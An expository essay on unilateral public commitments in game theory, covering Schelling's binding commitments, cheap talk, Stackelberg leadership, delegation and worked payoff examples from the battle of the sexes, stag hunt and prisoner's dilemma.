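# Unilateral Public Commitments as a Way to Coordinate Agents with Different Goals

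## What a unilateral public commitment is, and the games used to study it

A unilateral public commitment is a restriction that an agent (a person, firm, state or piece of software) openly places on its own future actions without needing anyone's consent. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, are interested in these commitments because they change what others expect the agent to do, and so can change how others act in their own interest. A commitment can leave all the agents better off even though they want different things, but it can also achieve nothing or start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

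Technical standards are an everyday case. Firms whose products have to work together all gain from sharing a standard, but each may prefer a different one. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways to resolve this. Firms can compete in the market, negotiate in a committee, build converters, or follow someone influential enough to impose a choice. Wal-Mart played that last role for radio-frequency identification chips, the small tags that let a reader identify goods at a distance, when it committed to a particular specification. Chip makers who wanted business from Wal-Mart's supply chain then had a good reason to build to that specification, without having to sign anything. Farrell and Simcoe find this route attractive because it is fast, but warn that the leader may be neither benevolent nor good at spotting the best technology.

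### Commitments, contracts and plain announcements

A joint contract also restricts what people may do later, but it takes effect only once every party has consented. In practice, a public commitment can be partly unilateral and partly contractual. In May 2023 Fortune (2023) reported that Ford's electric cars would use Tesla's charging connector from 2025, and in June Fortune (2023) described GM's decision to do the same as a blow to the rival standard, CCS. These commitments look a lot like the Wal-Mart chip case, but they were partly the carmakers' side of a bargain, since both companies also got access to Tesla's charging stations under deals with Tesla.

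A commitment also differs from a prediction, which gives others information without restricting the agent. A firm that says it will probably move to some standard is still free not to. A private resolution may bind the agent firmly, but others don't know about it, so they have no reason to act differently.

A declaration is any public statement by an agent of what it will do, whether or not anything holds the agent to it. It is binding if the speaker cannot break it, or would lose more than it gained by breaking it. An announcement, which economists also call cheap talk, is a declaration the speaker can make and break without losing anything. Real declarations often fall between the two. *Co Opetition and Prelaunch in Standard Setting for Developing Technologies* recounts how Philips and Sony published the technical features of their digital audio disc before a Japanese standards conference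 in 1981. Their rival JVC and its parent Matsushita then publicly supported the disc, and the industry avoided another fight like VHS against Betamax. A firm can still change a design after announcing it, but each rival that supports the design makes changing it less attractive.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its future AI systems, uses these words differently. It defines a commitment as a pledge about future action and calls it credible if adversaries believe the pledge will hold. An audience may be trusting enough to believe a pledge that binds nobody, or too suspicious to believe one that is binding.

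### How commitments hold, and whom they involve

A commitment device is whatever makes a commitment hold. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how AI research could help people and machines cooperate, distinguishes "hard" devices, which remove options, from "soft" ones, which leave the options in place but change the incentives for taking them. An invading army that burns its boats is using a hard device, because it can no longer retreat. A company that will owe a penalty if it breaks its word is using a soft one, because it can still break its word and pay.

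The difference matters most when circumstances change. An option that carries a penalty is still available, and a penalty that deters an agent today may look trivial once the gain from cheating has grown. Patell and Guest raise this worry about a government that promises restraint now and may be far more powerful later, when the damage to its reputation might not be nearly enough to make it keep its promise. Removing the option avoids the problem if the option stays removed and others can see that it is gone. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a software version, an AI agent whose possible actions do not include defection. This restricts the agent's user but not the counterparties, and it works because they can identify which system they are dealing with.

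Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish unilateral devices, which one agent can put into effect alone, from multilateral ones, which require several agents to consent, as a legal contract does. They call a commitment unconditional if it fixes what the agent does whatever happens, and conditional if the agent's action depends on what others do or have committed to.

A large firm that settles on a technical standard makes a unilateral, unconditional commitment. Dafoe and colleagues think this may be the most accessible kind of commitment, since the agent needs only some means of shaping its own options or incentives. They find it more common where a large first mover, such as an anchor tenant in a new development, can shift many people's expectations at once. Unilateral conditional commitments are harder to build, probably because the agent has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of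 behaviour. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is an attempt at one. Each participating US state commits to give all its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states make the same commitment. Once enough states have joined, the result is much like a single multilateral commitment.

Game theorists study commitments formally by adding a stage to an ordinary game. In the ordinary game, each player picks an action from their own set and receives a payoff that depends on everyone's picks. In a commitment game, players may first restrict their own actions, and then they play with those that remain. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In the first, taken from the economist Ludovic Renou, a player with action set *A* commits to a subset of *A* and must later choose from that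 subset. In the second, taken from Kalai and colleagues, a commitment is a rule that takes the other players' commitments as input and returns an action. Because those commitments are also rules of this kind, the definition refers back to itself, and the list of possible commitments can be infinite.

Players in Renou's kind of game may restrict themselves to a single action. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) points out that players in these models typically keep more than one, because a player who still has a choice can credibly threaten anyone who deviates.

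### Battle of the sexes: which equilibrium?

Much of the theory and many of the experiments can be reduced to three small games between two players, Row and Column. In the tables below, each cell lists Row's payoff first, and higher payoffs are better.

In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together. Row would rather go to the fights and Column to the ballet, and they have to choose at the same moment without talking. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, gives these payoffs:

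| | Column: Fights | Column: Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Fights** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Meeting at the fights is a Nash equilibrium because Row's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if Row alone left, and Column's from 1 to 0 if Column alone left. Meeting at the ballet is another. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other outcome is better for some agent and worse for none. Both meetings are also Pareto efficient, because moving from either one to the other lowers one agent's payoff by a point.

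The players have trouble coordinating because the game has two equilibria, which they rank in opposite orders, and neither player knows which one the other expects. Farrell and Simcoe describe the choice of a technical standard as the same game when firms agree that they want compatibility but disagree about the technology.

In a third equilibrium, the players randomise. If Column goes to the fights with probability *q*, Row expects 2*q* from the fights and 1 − *q* from the ballet, and these are equal when *q* is 1/3. By symmetry, each player goes to their own favourite place with probability 2/3. They then meet only four times in nine, and each expects 2/3 of a point, which is less than either would get by giving in. Crawford treats this as the natural prediction when the players have no way to tell their roles apart. He reports that people facing such games for the first time come fairly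 close to it, but do somewhat better on average.

When players move in sequence, a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that a player would not carry out. Suppose Column announces that it will go to the ballet no matter what. Row then chooses, and Column sees Row's choice before making its own. If Row believes the announcement, Row does best to go to the ballet as well. Neither gains by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and Column never has to carry out its threat. But if Row went to the fights anyway, Column would follow, because it would get 1 there and 0 alone at the ballet.

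A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out because it requires every planned reply in a game with several steps to be worth carrying out when its turn comes. In the only such equilibrium here, Row goes to the fights and Column plans to go wherever Row goes. Patell and Guest, citing the game theorist Reinhard Selten, similarly explain that a commitment is credible in game theory when others believe it because keeping it would be rational at the relevant time. Column could still make its threat credible if, before Row moved, it removed its own option of going to the fights, a kind of manoeuvre that Thomas Schelling made famous.

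### Stag hunt: is it safe?

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can take a deer only if everyone stays at their post, but any one of them can run off after a passing hare. Crawford uses these payoffs, following the game theorists Robert Aumann and Gary Charness:

| | Column: Stag | Column: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Row: Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Stag-Stag and Hare-Hare are both Nash equilibria. This time the players agree that Stag-Stag is better, and it is the only Pareto efficient outcome in the table. The obstacle is fear, because a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, while one who goes for the hare gets at least 7 whatever the other does.

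How confident would Row have to be? Let *p* be the probability that Column plays Stag.

- Stag gives Row 9*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 9*p*.
- Hare gives Row 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p*.

Stag is worth playing only if 9*p* is at least 7 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 7/8. If Row is 80 percent sure that Column will play Stag, Row should still play Hare, since Stag gives an expected payoff of 7.2 and Hare gives 7.8. At even odds, Stag gives 4.5 and Hare gives 7.5.

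This version of the game is demanding. In the one Dafoe and colleagues print, players get 1 each for hunting the stag together, 0 for hunting a hare and −1.2 for hunting the stag alone, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.55. How much reassurance a declaration must provide therefore depends heavily on the payoffs. In Crawford's version, a hare hunter gets 8 if the other player hunts the stag and only 7 otherwise, so even a player who intends to hunt hare would like the other to hunt the stag.

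Crawford reports that in experiments without communication, most people choose Hare and a few choose Stag the first time they play a game like this one. With enough experience of clear precedents, almost all groups settle into some equilibrium, though not necessarily the good one.

### Prisoner's dilemma: why not cheat?

In the prisoner's dilemma each player can cooperate or defect.

| | Column: Cooperate | Column: Defect |
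|---|---|---|
| **Row: Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row: Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by exactly one point in either case, and the same goes for Column. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is also the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto efficient, since both players would prefer 3 each. (Efficiency is not fairness. The outcome that gives one player 4 and the other nothing is efficient as well, because any change would cost the defector something.)

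In the stag hunt, a player who is confident enough that the other will cooperate does best by cooperating too. Here, though, Row would gain by defecting even if certain that Column would cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues note that the players already have complete information, so better understanding or more talk would not change the incentive to defect.

Researchers disagree about what a declaration needs to be effective. Schelling and those who follow him argue that it must be binding, because others will not change their plans in response to words the speaker can take back. Cheap-talk theorists answer that a nonbinding announcement can be enough if the speaker will want to follow through once others believe it. Others think the commitment has to be conditional, because an agent that promises to cooperate no matter what gives the other side no reason to cooperate. Some also warn that the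 ability to commit is itself a cause of conflict, because each side may rush to commit first and both may end up bound to incompatible commitments.

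## The case for binding oneself to an action

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known argument that a declaration has to bind the speaker. He starts with a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and a seller who would take much less. Any price in between is better for both of them than no sale, so each could concede a little more. Each knows this about the other, and so has little reason to believe the other's "final" offer.

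The buyer can escape this by making his offer truly final. In Schelling's example, he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off than walking away, since he would gain $1,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house, and she will take the money unless she refuses out of spite.

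The buyer got a better price by making some of his own options worse. Schelling calls it a paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." The buyer's ability to pay $19,000 hurt him because it was the reason the seller was holding out for that price. This seems odd because in a decision that affects nobody else, an extra option can't hurt, as one can always ignore it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he got the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

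### Commitments, threats and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) distinguishes ordinary commitments from threats. An ordinary commitment is unconditional and amounts to moving first. A threat depends on someone else's move, and the player who makes it would prefer not to carry it out when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is only a warning, because you would want to call them anyway. Telling him that you will shoot is a threat, and he has little reason to believe it unless you have left yourself no choice.

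Promises are harder to define. Schelling prefers to define a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as it chooses. He points out that companies have a legal "right" to be sued. This right is useful because a company that nobody could sue could not make a promise that anyone else could enforce, so it would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract.

A threat sometimes works only together with a promise. In one of Schelling's games, Column moves first and Row then replies:

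| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Up** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Row: Down** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

If Row is free to choose, it answers Left with Up and Right with Down. Column therefore picks Left and gets 5, leaving Row with 2. Row would like Column to pick Right, and could threaten to answer Left with Down, which would cut Column's payoff from Left to 1. The threat alone fails because Column still expects only 0 from Right. Row must also promise to answer Right with Up. Column then expects 4 from Right and 1 from Left, so it picks Right, and Row gets 4. Schelling sees the same structure in efforts to catch spies, who won't come forward under the threat of relentless pursuit unless the authorities also promise immunity to those who do.

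### Letting one player go first in the three games

Suppose Row makes an unconditional commitment in each of the three games from the previous section. Column sees the commitment and then does whatever is best for Column.

In the battle of the sexes, suppose Row commits to going to the fights. Column would rather join Row there than go to the ballet alone, so both go to the fights, where Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. Both do better than the 2/3 each would expect if they randomised, even though Column would have preferred that they both go to the ballet. In Schelling's version, a couple is arguing by telephone about where to have dinner, and the wife wins by saying where she is going and hanging up.

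Commitment works even better in the stag hunt. If Row commits to hunting the stag, Column gets 9 by joining and 8 by chasing a hare, so Column joins and each gets 9. Without the commitment, Column would have to be at least 7/8 sure that Row would hunt the stag before joining was worth the risk. The commitment gives Column that confidence without favouring either player.

Binding oneself to an action does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. If Row commits to cooperating, Column still gains by defecting, and Row gets 0. Row's best option is to commit to defecting, which gives each player 1, the same as without any commitment.

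An unconditional commitment to cooperate works only if the other player, once certain of it, wants to cooperate too. Schelling describes a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which only Row gains by cheating. Row's promise to cooperate is enough in this game, because Column was holding back only out of fear that Row would cheat. His real-world examples include a witness who would gladly promise silence to a criminal who might otherwise kill him, and a nation close to having a weapon for an unstoppable surprise attack. That nation might want to renounce the weapon, if it can find a way, so that its enemy has no reason to strike first in desperation. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma both players gain by cheating, so at least one of them would have to make cooperation depend on what the other does.

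### Two markets with opposite results

*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) suggests that the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg built perhaps the first model of commitment. He studied markets with two firms and argued that a firm gains by committing to a quantity before its rival chooses.

Suppose two firms have no costs and sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. A firm that makes *x* units while its rival makes *y* earns *x*(12 − *x* − *y*). Its best output is 6 − *y*/2, so it makes half a unit less for every extra unit its rival makes. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

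Now one firm commits to producing *x* before the other chooses. The follower will produce 6 − *x*/2, and the price will also be 6 − *x*/2, so the leader earns *x*(6 − *x*/2). This is highest when *x* is 6. The follower then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

The leader has to bind itself here. Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would prefer to cut back to 4.5 units and earn 20.25. A follower who expected this would make more than 3, and the leader's advantage would disappear. The leader gains 2.25 by cutting back if the follower makes 3, and gains 4 if a sceptical follower makes 4, so a penalty of 5 for cutting back would be enough in either case. In the battle of the sexes and the stag hunt, by contrast, once a player's commitment has persuaded the other, the player gains nothing by breaking it.

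Firms that compete on price behave differently. Suppose each of two firms sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, again with no costs. If a firm charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, it earns *p*(12 − 2*p* + *r*), and its best price is 3 + *r*/4. If they choose at the same time, both charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32. If one firm commits to a price *p* first, the follower charges 3 + *p*/4. The leader then earns *p*(15 − 1.75*p*), which is highest at a price of about 4.29, and the follower charges about 4.07.

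| | Each firm, choosing at once | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantities** | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| **Prices** | 32 | 32.14 | 33.15 |

In both markets the leader wants its rival to compete less hard, by making less or charging more. When firms choose quantities, the rival's best reply to a larger output is to produce less, so the leader produces more, which lowers the price the rival gets. When firms choose prices, the leader raises its own price because the rival's best reply is to raise its price too, and this sends customers to the rival. Economists call actions of the first sort strategic substitutes and actions of the second sort strategic complements.

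The follower does better than the leader in the price game because it can slightly undercut a price the leader can no longer change. The gains are also small, since both firms would earn 36 if they could agree to charge 6. "Better for both" refers only to the firms. Their customers pay more when a firm leads on price and less when a firm leads on quantity.

### What leading is worth

The ability to commit does not always help a player who can commit only to a single action. In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails. Row wins a point from Column if the coins match and loses a point to Column if they don't. When both randomise evenly, each has an expected score of 0. If Row has to commit openly to heads, Column shows tails and Row loses a point.

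Row does better by committing to a coin toss and letting Column see the odds but not the result. Column then has nothing to exploit, and Row is back to an expected payoff of 0. In other games, randomising can earn the leader more than any single action. Consider this one:

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Row: Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up always gives Row one point more than Down, so if both players move at the same time, Column expects Up and chooses Left, and Row gets 2. If Row commits to Down, Column chooses Right and Row gets 3. Row does even better by committing to playing Up just under half the time, which is as often as it can without making Column switch to Left. Column still chooses Right, and Row gets almost 3.5.

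von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a general result about such commitments. In a two-player game with finitely many actions, a leader who may commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game played simultaneously. The basic reason is simple. The leader can always commit to the strategy it would have used in its favourite equilibrium, and the follower's action in that equilibrium is still a best reply. Ties complicate the proof, because a follower who is indifferent might choose the reply that the leader likes least. Von Stengel and Zamir therefore compare the whole range of payoffs the leader might get with the whole range of Nash payoffs. Their guarantee covers only the leader, and the quantity example shows that a follower can lose badly.

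*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) helps explain why committing to a single action did so well in the battle of the sexes and the stag hunt. It shows that, in two-player games without certain kinds of ties, if the leader's best commitment is a single action, then that action and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium. If they did not, the leader would gain by switching to another action while the follower's reply stayed the same. The leader could get part of that gain by committing to play the other action a small fraction of the time, too rarely to change the follower's reply, so the original commitment could not have been the best one. In small games like these, committing to a single action is therefore most useful for selecting among equilibria that already exist.

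Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that randomising doesn't help a leader if followers observe its actual action before they move, because they respond to that action. It can help when followers know the long-run frequencies of the leader's actions but not today's choice, as might be true of a thief who has watched a guard's rounds for months. Other restrictions on what a leader can commit to may also hurt it. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders who can commit only to certain sets of actions. If the sets divide the leader's options into non-overlapping intervals, such as low, medium and high output, the leader's payoff stays between its payoffs from simultaneous play and from full commitment. If the sets don't divide the options this way, its payoff can fall below its worst payoff from simultaneous play.

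An agent that wants to use this power also has to work out which commitment is best. Sauerberg and Oesterheld credit Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm with the first study, in 2006, of how hard that calculation is. It is easy with one follower. For each of the follower's actions, the leader finds the most profitable mix of its own actions that would make the follower choose that action, then keeps the best result. Each step is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. The calculation is much harder with several followers who also respond to one another. *Leadership in singleton congestion games* reports that with just two followers who play a Nash equilibrium between themselves, even a reasonable approximation cannot be computed efficiently in general, under a standard assumption in computer science. The problem becomes easy again if a shared signal can coordinate the followers'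 choices. The hardness results describe the worst case, so they don't rule out good commitments in particular games with many players, but a leader cannot count on finding the best one.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the leader promise payments that depend on the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row, as leader, could commit to cooperating and to paying Column 1 if Column also cooperates. Column would then get 4 either way, and if Column cooperates, Row keeps 2, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. But Row does better still by committing to defect and paying Column 1 to cooperate. Column then gets 1 either way, and Row keeps 3 if Column cooperates. (In both cases Row can pay slightly more to break the tie.) Row's best commitment therefore leaves Column no better off than mutual defection, even though the first commitment would have helped them both.

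### Handing the decision to someone else

Schelling's buyer would not need a bet if he were an agent whose board had authorised him to pay at most $16,000. If the board cannot meet again for months and the seller knows it, the buyer's limited authority commits him to that maximum, as the penalty for losing the bet would. A messenger carrying an offer with a deadline is similarly bound once he is too far away to receive new instructions.

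Other agents keep their discretion but have different incentives. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver, because it has to protect its reputation for future claims. He works through a small game to show how such a difference can help. Column moves first, and the cells give the payoffs of Row, Column and an agent whom Row might appoint:

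| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

If Row replies in person, Row will answer Left with Up and Right with Down. Column therefore chooses Right and gets 5, while Row gets 1. The agent, however, prefers Up in either case. Once Row has irrevocably handed the decision to the agent, Column would get only 2 from Right, so Column chooses Left and gets 3, while Row gets 5. Even if Row has to pay the agent's 2 out of that, Row keeps 3, compared with 1 before. Row gains from appointing the agent because the agent's preferences differ from Row's.

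The same device can keep the quantity leader from cutting back. Suppose the owner of one firm hires a manager who maximizes profit plus 3 for every unit sold. If the rival makes 3 units, this manager makes 6, the quantity the owner wanted to commit to. A rival that knows about the contract and expects 6 will make 3, and the owner earns 18 before paying the manager. But if both owners hire such managers, the firms produce so much that each owner earns less than the original 16.

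Delegation works only if the owner can't quietly take the decision back. Contracts with third parties can also be undone, as Schelling points out in his house example. The seller could find the person on the other side of the buyer's bet and offer a modest sum to cancel it, while threatening to sell at $16,000 if that person refuses. At that price the third party would collect nothing from the bet, so they might as well take the money. Schelling suggests betting with so many people that the seller could not afford to negotiate with them all, or using a specialist firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

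### Who goes first, and what holds the commitment

The calculations above assume that one player leads, that the others see what it has done, and that it cannot reverse its move. The theory explains much less about how these conditions arise. In a talk on leadership games, von Stengel points out that the order of moves is hard to explain from within the game, because both players tend to want the same position, whether first or second. Each firm in the quantity market would like to lead, but if both commit to making 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. In the price market, each firm would rather wait for the other to move. The stag hunt is unusual because neither player cares who leads, as long as one of them does.

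Schelling acknowledges that binding oneself is difficult. He imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as unbreakable, so that the first person to name a price wins and bargaining theory is mostly a matter of strategy and communication. In the actual world, he writes, people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit, and most of the methods they try are ambiguous or only occasionally available. For example, governments make public statements before a negotiation to stir up opinion at home that would punish any concession. How well this works depends on the country, and a democratic government may be able to bind itself in ways that a totalitarian one cannot. Even the parties may not know how strong such a commitment is.

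This also makes the theory hard to check against history. Schelling's evidence is largely well-chosen anecdotes, and he concedes that an observer can seldom tell whether someone used the tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of his work on bargaining, argues that he misrepresented what happened between the two sides in the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War, which he used to illustrate and justify his approach. The payoffs in the examples above follow from their assumptions and don't depend on these historical cases. But they apply to a real dispute only if the parties can make commitments that hold, and Schelling regarded that as mainly a question about institutions, to be settled case by case.

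## The case that a plain announcement can be enough

Binding oneself is difficult, as Schelling admitted, but in some games it may be unnecessary. In the battle of the sexes and the stag hunt, Row has no reason to break its commitment once Column has responded to it. A penalty for breaking it would serve only to convince Column, so Row wouldn't need one if it could convince Column just by saying what it was going to do.

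Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject the objection that a speaker who faces no penalty for lying has no reason to tell the truth. Words don't change anyone's payoff directly, but listeners act on them, and those actions affect payoffs. If the speaker wants much the same thing as the listener, a lie that leads the listener into a mistake hurts the speaker too.

In one example, Susan and Roberto are leaving work in separate cars and want to have dinner together. Their town has three good restaurants, where eating together is worth 3 to each of them, and a worse one by the railway station, where it is worth 1. Susan says she is going to the second restaurant. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, and then she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want to mislead him, because she would end up eating alone. So he can believe her, although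 nothing forces her to keep her word.

Schelling emphasised that people can coordinate without talking by settling on an obvious place. When he asked people where they would meet someone in New York if they had forgotten to arrange a spot, the most common answer was Grand Central Station. If Susan and Roberto relied on the local equivalent, they would meet at the station and get 1 each. Farrell and Rabin argue that obvious places are rarely the best ones, because nobody chose them with the occasion in mind, and that two people who need to coordinate can usually just talk.

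However, Roberto can rationally ignore everything Susan says. If he does, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, he is right to ignore her. Every game in which talk doesn't directly affect payoffs has an equilibrium like this, called a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but don't believe that people who share a language behave this way. They think people start from the ordinary meaning of a remark and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, and that those who refuse to presume that words mean anything tend to fail to coordinate with others.

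### Which announcements to believe

The economist Joseph Farrell argued that listeners should believe an announcement about what the speaker will do if it is self-committing. An announcement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it.

Baliga and Morris (2002) state the test formally in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*. The speaker's payoff is *u*(*a*, *c*) when the speaker plays *a* and the listener plays *c*, and *b*(*a*) is the listener's best reply to *a*. Announcing *a* is self-committing if *u*(*a*, *b*(*a*)) is greater than *u*(*a*′, *b*(*a*)) for every other action *a*′. This means that *a* and the best reply to it form a Nash equilibrium, and the speaker would do strictly worse by switching to another action.

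A stricter test is whether the announcement is also self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if the speaker intends to carry it out. Baliga and Morris define this for a whole game as the condition that, for every action *a*, *u*(*a*, *b*(*a*)) is greater than *u*(*a*, *c*) for every other reply *c*. Whatever the speaker is about to do, it must prefer the listener's best reply to that action.

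Here is how Row's most hopeful announcement does in each of the three standard games:

| Row announces | If Column believes it, does Row want to keep it? | If Row plans the opposite, does Row want Column to believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| **"Fights"** (battle of the sexes) | Yes. Row gets 2 by keeping it and 0 by breaking it. | No. Row would be at the ballet, and gets 0 if Column goes to the fights and 1 if Column comes too. |
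| **"Stag"** (stag hunt) | Yes. Row gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. | Yes. Row would be hunting hare, and gets 8 if Column hunts the stag and 7 if Column hunts hare. |
| **"Cooperate"** (prisoner's dilemma) | No. Column defects, so Row gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. | Row would like Column to cooperate, but Column defects whether it believes Row or not. |

The announcement "fights" passes both tests, so Column has good reason to believe it. If only Row can speak, Row gets 2 by naming the fights and 1 by naming the ballet, so Row names the fights and Column goes there too. The two are certain to meet, and the outcome is the same as if Row had bound itself.

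In the prisoner's dilemma, announcing "I will cooperate" fails for the same reason that a binding commitment to cooperate did. Talk has no effect if the game is played once and the payoffs in the table are accurate. But Farrell and Rabin note that people playing for moderate stakes often behave as though they would rather cooperate if the other player does. For such people the payoffs in the table are incomplete, and their game is closer to a stag hunt, where talk might work.

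An announcement can also replace Schelling's kind of commitment only if the announced action is self-committing. Such an action is always part of a Nash equilibrium, so an announcement can help players choose between a game's existing equilibria but can't lead them to any other outcome. In the quantity market of the previous section, the leader had to bind itself to making 6 units because it would otherwise have cut back once its rival had reduced output, so an announcement of 6 is not self-committing. The leader can credibly announce only 4, which it would have made anyway.

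### Aumann's objection

The announcement "I will hunt the stag" is self-committing but not self-signalling, and this became the main point of dispute. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such an announcement may give the listener no information. If Row plans to hunt hare, it gains an extra point by convincing Column that it will hunt the stag. If Row plans to hunt the stag, it also wants Column to believe so. Row will therefore say "stag" in both cases, and Column can't tell which it plans to hunt.

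Suppose Column initially thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Row will hunt the stag. If Row would make the same announcement whether or not it planned to hunt the stag, Column should still think 60 percent after hearing it. Column needs to be at least 87.5 percent sure before the stag is worth the risk, so it hunts hare. On this view, an agreement between the two is no better, because each hunter gains if the other keeps it, whether or not he plans to keep it himself. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann as concluding that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do."

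If Row expected Column to believe its announcement of "stag", it would hunt the stag. A speaker who announces "stag" but hunts hare expects the announcement to have some effect, but not enough to make hunting the stag the better choice. Suppose Row thinks the announcement will raise the chance that Column hunts the stag from 20 to 50 percent. Hunting the stag would then give Row 4.5 on average and hunting hare would give it 7.5, so Row hunts hare. Row still makes the announcement, because without it hunting hare would have given Row only 7.2 on average.

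The objection depends entirely on the difference between the payoffs of 8 and 7. In the version of the stag hunt that Dafoe and colleagues use, a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the other player does, so they gain nothing by misleading the other player. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports laboratory results that fit this pattern. Agreements were more fragile when players strictly preferred that their opponent make a particular choice.

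Farrell and Rabin saw the force of the argument but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. This is more a hunch than a proof, but they support it with a business example. The two firms in the quantity market meet repeatedly, each making 4 units and earning 16. One proposes that both cut output to 3, which would earn them 18 each, and that both go back to 4 for good if either cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, each will want to keep to the plan as long as the other does, so the proposal is self-committing. But it isn't self-signalling, since a firm that stayed at 4 while its rival cut to 3 would earn 20 for a while. By Aumann's reasoning, such proposals should have no effect. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support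 the law.

### Speakers who really would mislead

The dispute is hard to settle within the stag hunt itself, because everyone knows everyone's payoffs and the dishonest speaker is only hypothetical. Baliga and Morris add private information, so that such a speaker could actually exist. In their example, two firms each decide whether to invest in a new technology. Each gets a return of 100 if both invest and no return otherwise. Firm 2 is known to have a cost of 90. Firm 1's cost, which only Firm 1 knows, has an 80% chance of being 90 and a 20% chance of being 110, in which case it will never invest.

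Without communication, Firm 2 stays out. Even if Firm 1 always invested when its cost was low, Firm 2 would gain 10 four times in five and lose 90 one time in five by investing, an average loss of 10. Knowing this, Firm 1 stays out too, even when its cost is low.

If Firm 1 speaks first, the outcome depends on a small, direct side effect that each firm's investment has on the other's profit.

- Suppose the side effect is a loss of 1. If Firm 1 has a high cost, it will admit it, because it isn't going to invest and would rather that Firm 2 didn't either. Firm 2 can therefore believe a claim of low cost. Both firms invest when Firm 1's cost is low, and each gets 9.
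- Suppose it is a gain of 1. Firm 1 would now like Firm 2 to invest even when its own cost is high, so it claims a low cost either way. Firm 2 learns nothing, and no equilibrium has any investment.

Investing together would be worth 11 to each firm in the second case and only 9 in the first, but the change that made this outcome more valuable also made it impossible to reach, even though both firms want it. The harm comes from the change's side effect on a firm that is not going to invest, which also gains when the other firm invests. If only low-cost firms gained from the other's investment, a high-cost Firm 1 would have no reason to lie.

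Baliga and Morris prove a general version of this. If the listener has just two actions, and the speaker always prefers the same one whatever it knows or plans to do, no message can affect what the listener does in any equilibrium, because every speaker would switch to whichever message made the favoured action more likely. The result is hard to extend, though, and they construct examples in which messages convey some information when the listener has three actions or when both players talk.

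They also show that a speaker can tell the whole truth if the game is self-signalling and honesty leads to the equilibrium the speaker likes best. The second condition matters too. If Firm 2's investment lowers Firm 1's payoff by 11, a low-cost Firm 1 gets −1 when both invest and 0 when neither does, so it will pretend to have a high cost to keep both firms on the old technology.

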